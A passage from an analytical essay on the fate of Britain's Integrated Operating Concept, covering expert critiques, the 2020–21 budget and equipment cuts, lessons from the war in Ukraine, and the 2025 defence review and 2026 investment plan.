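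Later drone prices support Bronk's view. According to RUSI's *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones*, a one-way attack drone costs from about $25,000 for the simplest model to well over $150,000 with jet propulsion or electronic warfare equipment. A wave of 500 can easily cost more than $35 million, as much as a salvo of advanced cruise missiles, which carry better warheads and are more likely to get through. In a later paper, reported in UK Defence Journal's *New paper warns NATO against replacing firepower with drones*, Bronk still held that massed drones should not replace traditional weapons.

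This is a stronger argument against relying on cheap swarms than against the ministry's fears for its large platforms. An attacker might think it worth spending $35 million on drones or cruise missiles to sink a warship that cost hundreds of millions.

In his own chapter, Watling questioned the network that would connect every sensor to every weapon. He thought it could transform war at sea but would help air forces less, and that it faced huge technical hurdles on land, where an enemy would jam the signals. A fleet has a few large ships with plenty of electrical power and a clear horizon, while an army has thousands of small radios scattered among hills and buildings. The threat has since grown. In Ukraine, infantry companies now have their own electronic warfare capability, according to RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*.

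Watling later proposed a more modest design, with separate networks for different jobs, in a RUSI study that The Republic of Agora (2023) reproduced. One network, carrying little data but highly reliable, would help small units keep track of each other. Another would move targeting data quickly over whatever link was available, with rules for which messages went first. A combat cloud reached by satellite would serve headquarters, which can tolerate delays in sending orders and collecting reports. The cloud would have a much smaller role than in the documents, where it links the whole force.

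Nick Reynolds, another RUSI researcher, wrote the chapter on the size of the army. He agreed that technology lets fewer soldiers do more, but argued that below a certain size a land force loses its usefulness very quickly. Even for a limited war, he put the minimum at a deployable division, which usually has more than 10,000 soldiers. Besides fighting, an army has to occupy ground and train, transport and supply its troops. A commander without reserves must put keeping the force alive first, which rules out many tactics. Reynolds thought early setbacks especially likely in a future war because nobody has good data on how new technology will perform, so an army must be large enough to fail and recover. The ministry itself warned that it would have to "take risk, accept some failure", and a small force has less room for either.

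### Letting experiments decide

The ministry had anticipated some of this criticism. It wrote in both versions of the concept that the right combinations of technology would be hard to predict, that Britain could not abandon its current force at once, and that older platforms "retain utility". It wanted to set aside money, units and training time for experiments. In the note on multi-domain integration, it told planners to treat partial and degraded connections as normal. It also warned that a more integrated force is a more tempting target, and that a large British advantage in information could tempt an opponent to strike first.

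In 2022, Bronk and Cranny-Evans found that Britain still had a conceptual aim but "no concrete plan" for reaching it. Britain could not afford to connect everything, so they recommended the method of a US Navy programme. The navy had picked one mission, defence against aircraft and missiles, and written common data standards into the contracts for the few ships, aircraft and missiles that mattered most to it. Those ships and aircraft could then share one radar picture and guide each other's missiles in flight. Britain could do the same for a few missions and decide which equipment did not need connecting.

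That approach fits the ministry's belief in experiment, but experiments can determine what to retire only if someone has the power to act on the results. The documents set no test for deciding which platforms were sunset, and calling a programme a "system" proved little. Stringer noted that the teams behind the future combat aircraft and the army's air defences both claimed to be building a "system of systems", but they were not developing their equipment together even though both aimed to control the air. His staff's experimentation working group had no authority over budgets or contracts. He wanted a stronger central group that could confront managers with evidence against their existing programmes.

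## What did Britain do with the concept, and how did it fare after the invasion of Ukraine?

Defense News pointed out at the time that Carter had launched the concept without explaining how Britain would pay for it. Analysts in London thought the ministry might balance its books by retiring conventional equipment early, including much of the tank force. Forces News reported that senior officials had asked the Treasury for more money, but a massive increase looked unlikely. In Al Jundi's *Military Transformation The UK’s new integrated operating concept*, Julian Richards, a security scholar at the University of Buckingham, asked whether economics had driven the concept as much as geopolitics had. He wrote that every British defence review since the Second World War had stressed the need for cuts, particularly to heavy equipment.

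### The settlement of November 2020

In November 2020 the Treasury was more generous than expected, giving the ministry £16.5 billion more over four years than planned. Ministers usually quoted £24 billion for the same settlement. According to the National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2021 to 2031* (2022), the smaller figure is the increase over a budget growing slightly faster than inflation, and the larger one is the increase over a budget frozen in cash.

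The Ministry of Defence's Command Paper of March 2021, *Defence in a competitive age* (2021), set out how the ministry would use the settlement and stated that it now had the resources to deliver the concept. The auditors were less sure, because some of the money had to cover old shortfalls. The ministry had already announced a new combat aircraft, a replacement nuclear warhead and a new radar for the Typhoon fighter without including their full costs in its plans. Together they added about £17 billion in costs over ten years. The ministry calculated that its equipment plan had £4.3 billion to spare, but its own cost analysts expected the projects they had examined to overrun by £7.6 billion.

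Most of the new equipment money went to platforms. Crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft made up about two-thirds of the value of the eight largest new programmes that the National Audit Office listed. The extra Boxer armoured vehicles cost £2.4 billion, more than twice the £1 billion for the digital backbone, on which the rest of the concept depended.

The ministry also promised at least £6.6 billion for research and development over four years. The auditors could not confirm that this was an increase, because the ministry had changed how it measured this spending. They also doubted that Britain would use all the results. The ministry had set aside only 0.4% of the equipment budget for turning promising research into usable equipment, and had no money to develop an electronic warfare version of one of its missiles, even though it had decided the forces should have it.

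### What the concept explains, and what the budget explains

In the Command Paper, the ministry summarised the concept's requirements and wrote that they "have driven our future capability plans." This is most believable of the additions, which put the concept's "engage" function into practice. The army gained a Ranger Regiment of four battalions to train partner forces and, if necessary, accompany them in dangerous places, and a brigade of specialists in building up other countries' armies. The ministry also planned to expand its network of defence attachés and staffs abroad by a third and to station patrol ships permanently overseas.

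The ministry was more cautious about building forces to operate and adapting them for war. It wrote in the Command Paper that a force designed mainly for a major conflict would become one "also designed for permanent and persistent global engagement". By including "also", it dropped most of Carter's reversal of priorities. Wallace told MPs in *Defence Secretary oral statement on the Defence Command Paper* that warfighting would remain the forces' "primary function". Yet elsewhere in the Command Paper the ministry described the army's new structure as "optimised to operate", so the paper could be read as supporting either priority.

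The main cuts appear below, with the savings that the National Audit Office found in the ministry's working papers. The earlier retirement dates come from *The UK's Integrated Review and Defence Command Paper* (Anderson, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021), an analysis for the defence publisher Janes.

| Decision | Reason in the Command Paper | Saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Army down from 76,000 trained full-time soldiers to 72,500 by 2025 | Self-sufficient brigades need fewer separate units | Outside the equipment figures |
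| 148 Challenger tanks upgraded, the rest retired | Some army vehicles were past their planned life | None listed |
| No upgrade for the Warrior infantry vehicle | The same, and money for Boxer | £863 million |
| Hercules transport aircraft out in 2023, about 12 years early | The A400M fleet would do more | £1,146 million |
| 24 early Typhoons out by 2025 instead of 2040 | Limited use in a digital environment | £99 million |
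| Three E-7 radar aircraft instead of five | None | £715 million |

The early Typhoons come closest to Carter's idea of a sunset capability, but retiring them saved the least of the cuts with costed savings. Retiring the Hercules saved the most, but it fits the concept poorly because a force spread around the world needs transport aircraft. Jack Watling made this point in his RUSI analysis of the review.

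Other savings can be explained only by budget pressure. Almost half of the £4.35 billion that the ministry expected to save in the first four years came from delaying purchases, and over ten years those delays would cost more than they saved. Delaying new Chinook helicopters by three years saved £1 billion at first but would add £295 million to the bill by 2031. The auditors also listed a £125 million cut to Britain's ability to gain an "information advantage" over potential adversaries outside conflict. The ministry made this cut in the first budget after the launch, even though competing for information short of war was close to the concept's whole purpose.

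Wallace had a good argument for smaller numbers. He recalled serving in an army that had three armoured divisions in Germany on paper but could muster much less. He told MPs he would rather have fewer units that worked than count regiments and send them to war in Snatch Land Rovers, the lightly protected vehicles in which British soldiers had died in Iraq and Afghanistan. But this argument for counting forces honestly would have been just as good without the concept.

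The muddle arose partly because the services based their plans on the concept before 10 Downing Street had set priorities. They presented those plans in September 2020. According to Watling, the navy would send its carrier group east, and the army would operate from small bases abroad with special forces and long-range weapons. The Downing Street team replied that Russia was still the greatest threat and that the Indo-Pacific was a secondary interest.

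The army had done little over the summer to challenge rumours that it would lose its armour. It now found that tanks and Warriors were central to its case, and it built its November wargames around them. The ministry then dropped the Warrior upgrade late in the process, so the army had to work out afterwards how many Boxers it needed and how to equip them. Watling thought many of the individual trade-offs were logical, but not "integrated".

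### Three radar aircraft

The E-7 Wedgetail carries a large radar that tracks aircraft and ships over long distances, and its crew can direct fighters towards them. About a week before Carter's speech, the ministry confirmed that it might buy three instead of five as part of an effort to cut costs, so the idea of buying fewer did not originate in the concept.

Watling objected that Britain needs at least four aircraft to guarantee that one is always available to patrol, because they spend so much time in maintenance and training. With three, he wrote, the ministry would get "the least utility for the greatest cost" and fall short of its commitments to NATO.

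No theory of warfare on offer in 2020 supported buying three E-7 radar aircraft. Stringer had suggested testing whether cheap sensors and AI could replace the aircraft, in which case Britain needed none. Two RUSI researchers later argued that it was one of the first sensors to connect to the network, which meant Britain needed four or more. The ministry also retired the older Sentry radar aircraft in 2021, accepting a two-year gap until the E-7 was due in 2023, but the E-7 was still not in service at the end of 2025.

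In the 2026 preface to his essay, Stringer cited the E-7's troubles elsewhere as support for his doubts. He wrote that the American programme was no longer secure because many in Congress feared that events would overtake the aircraft, and that NATO had chosen a cheaper replacement for its own Sentries. He seems to have the American politics backwards. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed cancelling the E-7, partly because it might not survive in contested airspace, and Congress resisted. Stringer had, however, raised the same concern about survival in 2020. NATO's choice, which he says lets it afford more aircraft, supports buying cheaper equipment in larger numbers, but it does not show that a mass of small sensors can do the same job.

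Stringer had questioned two other programmes in 2020, the Crowsnest naval radar and the Watchkeeper drone. The ministry kept both in the Command Paper and promised to upgrade Watchkeeper. In November 2024 a new government announced that it would scrap Watchkeeper.

### The invasion of Ukraine

In November 2021, the month Carter stepped down, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told MPs that the days of big tank battles on the European land mass were over. Russia invaded Ukraine three months later with columns of armour and well over 100,000 troops.

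The invasion refuted Carter's claim that none of Britain's rivals could afford to go to war as Britain defined it. The ministry had already retreated from that position in the Command Paper, where it wrote that adversaries were "prepared to use hard military force to confront us". In Carter's defence, Moscow expected Kyiv to fall within days, which would have been a fait accompli of the kind he warned about. But a failed fait accompli can turn into a long war, and Britain had planned to cut the number of soldiers and tanks it would have for one.

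Wallace had described the Command Paper as a shift "from mass mobilisation to information age speed, readiness and relevance". In September 2022 Russia called up 300,000 reservists. Both armies fired thousands of artillery shells a day, and Britain and its allies struggled to replace what they gave Ukraine. In early 2023 Britain sent Ukraine 14 Challenger tanks, equal to nearly a tenth of the fleet it planned to keep. That July, the ministry promised another £2.5 billion for ammunition and stockpiles but did not reverse the cut to the army.

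The concept's account of the battlefield has held up much better in the war. Carter had described a competition between hiding and finding, and in Ukraine small drones watch the front so closely that soldiers and vehicles in the open are soon attacked. Al Carns, a former Royal Marine who became a defence minister in 2024, said that drones now cause the overwhelming majority of casualties there, according to UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns UK must adapt faster or risk future war*. He added that one drone can replace several artillery rounds, which greatly reduces the supplies an army has to move.

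Ukraine also built something close to the shared network that the concept called for. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a common digital map, which units use to find targets and pass them on. The sceptics were right that jamming would be severe, but Ukraine has kept a useful network running despite it.

The war in Ukraine has required both technology and mass. Drones are useful there because both sides have enormous numbers of them and replace them constantly, and infantry still have to hold the ground. The Integrated Operating Concept covered part of this when it warned about platforms that Britain could not replace. That warning implied buying large numbers of cheap systems. In 2021, however, the ministry cut the number of expensive platforms and left swarming drones largely to its research programmes, so for some years Britain had fewer expensive platforms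 and not many cheap systems to replace them.

Ukraine also tested whether competing below the threshold deters war. Britain had trained Ukrainian soldiers since 2015, a clear example of "engage". In June 2021 the destroyer HMS Defender sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, as the ministry had suggested under "constrain". Russia invaded anyway. Britain's effort was small and nobody had promised to fight for Ukraine, so this is weak evidence about what a larger effort might do. But Russia has not invaded the Baltic states, where NATO troops are present and the alliance has promised to fight. The difference fits Sidharth Kaushal's argument that the defender's willingness to escalate sets the threshold. The training may have done more to help Ukraine fight once the war began than to deter the invasion.

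### Stringer looks back

Stringer wrote in 2026 that his staff had foreseen much of this. He recalled that by August 2020 they were finishing a detailed study of what an integrated British force should look like in 2024. Its scenario was a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and the first tactical problem was swarms of cheap attack drones. The study proposed a cloud-based targeting system that used AI to process large amounts of data, and both industry and the services advised that the force was achievable. In his view, Ukraine and Israel have since built such a system, while Britain took too long.

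Nobody outside government can check this account, because the study is marked "Official Sensitive" and remains unpublished. Stringer also has a stake in it, because his staff wrote the concept and he is now a senior fellow at Policy Exchange, according to his *The Say-Do Gaps In Defence* (2026). If his memory is accurate, the organisation that wrote the concept was planning around a large Russian war in the same weeks that Carter was preparing to say that no rival could afford one, which makes his speech harder to explain.

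### The Strategic Defence Review and the end of the concept

A Labour government took office in July 2024 and published its Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025. The review called for the forces to move to "warfighting readiness" and for a "NATO first" policy. It reversed the concept's order of priorities by putting preparation for a war in Europe first and treating attacks short of war as part of the same Russian threat.

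Much of the rest would have been familiar to Carter. The reviewers wanted the ministry to design an "Integrated Force" whose parts would fight together, with far more AI and autonomy. They also wanted a "digital targeting web" by 2027. This was the part of the old digital backbone that would let a sensor in one service quickly pass a target to a weapon in another. Stringer found the early reports on the web "encouraging, if sketchy".

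The reviewers proposed a mix for the army known as 20-40-40: 20% crewed vehicles and aircraft, 40% reusable drones that the army can accept losing, and 40% single-use weapons such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. Two weeks later, General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said he wanted to spend half the money on the crewed 20% and half on everything else, Janes reported.

Walker gave the example of two attack helicopters, which together carry enough weapons to destroy 16 targets from 16 kilometres away. Buying two more helicopters would raise that to 32 targets. Spending the same money on drones to accompany the original pair would raise it to more than 200.

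This is the clearest statement anyone in the army has made of what it might gain from a sunrise capability. Walker counted the weapons carried, however, and an enemy will jam or shoot down many cheap drones before they hit anything. Even if five out of six failed, the drones would still match the two extra helicopters on his figures, without the army risking any more pilots. The calculation depends on the drones costing as little as he assumed, which Justin Bronk disputes.

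On 12 June 2025, ten days after the review came out, the Ministry of Defence withdrew the Integrated Operating Concept from its list of current publications, stating that it was "no longer current". The ministry gave no reason and named no successor, so a link with the review is a guess, though a plausible one. By then the army had published its own Land Operating Concept. General Sir Patrick Sanders, Walker's predecessor, called it the army's most robustly evidenced conceptual work in over three decades, according to the British Army's *Army announces new way of winning future wars*. The land concept covers only one service, so it cannot replace a concept whose main purpose was to integrate all of them.

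### Paying for it again

The review left funding to a Defence Investment Plan, which the government published on 30 June 2026 after long delays. The plan sets out £298 billion of defence spending between 2026 and 2030, including an increase of £15 billion, according to Army Technology's *The UK Defence Investment Plan remains unclear* (2026). It allocates £5 billion over four years to drones and autonomous systems, according to Singsit's *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* (2026).

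That is less than 2% of the total. The comparison is a little unfair, since the total also covers salaries, buildings and nuclear submarines, and Walker's half-and-half split applied only to the army's fighting equipment. It is still a small share for weapons that, according to Carns, cause most of the casualties in the largest war in Europe since 1945. Carns argued for "a high, low mix" of expensive equipment and cheap drones.

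Gray (2026), in *The UK's £298B Defence Investment Plan At A Glance*, thought the plan raised more questions than it answered, and his headline asked whether it was a new design for the forces or creative accounting. Richards had asked a similar question about the Integrated Operating Concept in 2020.
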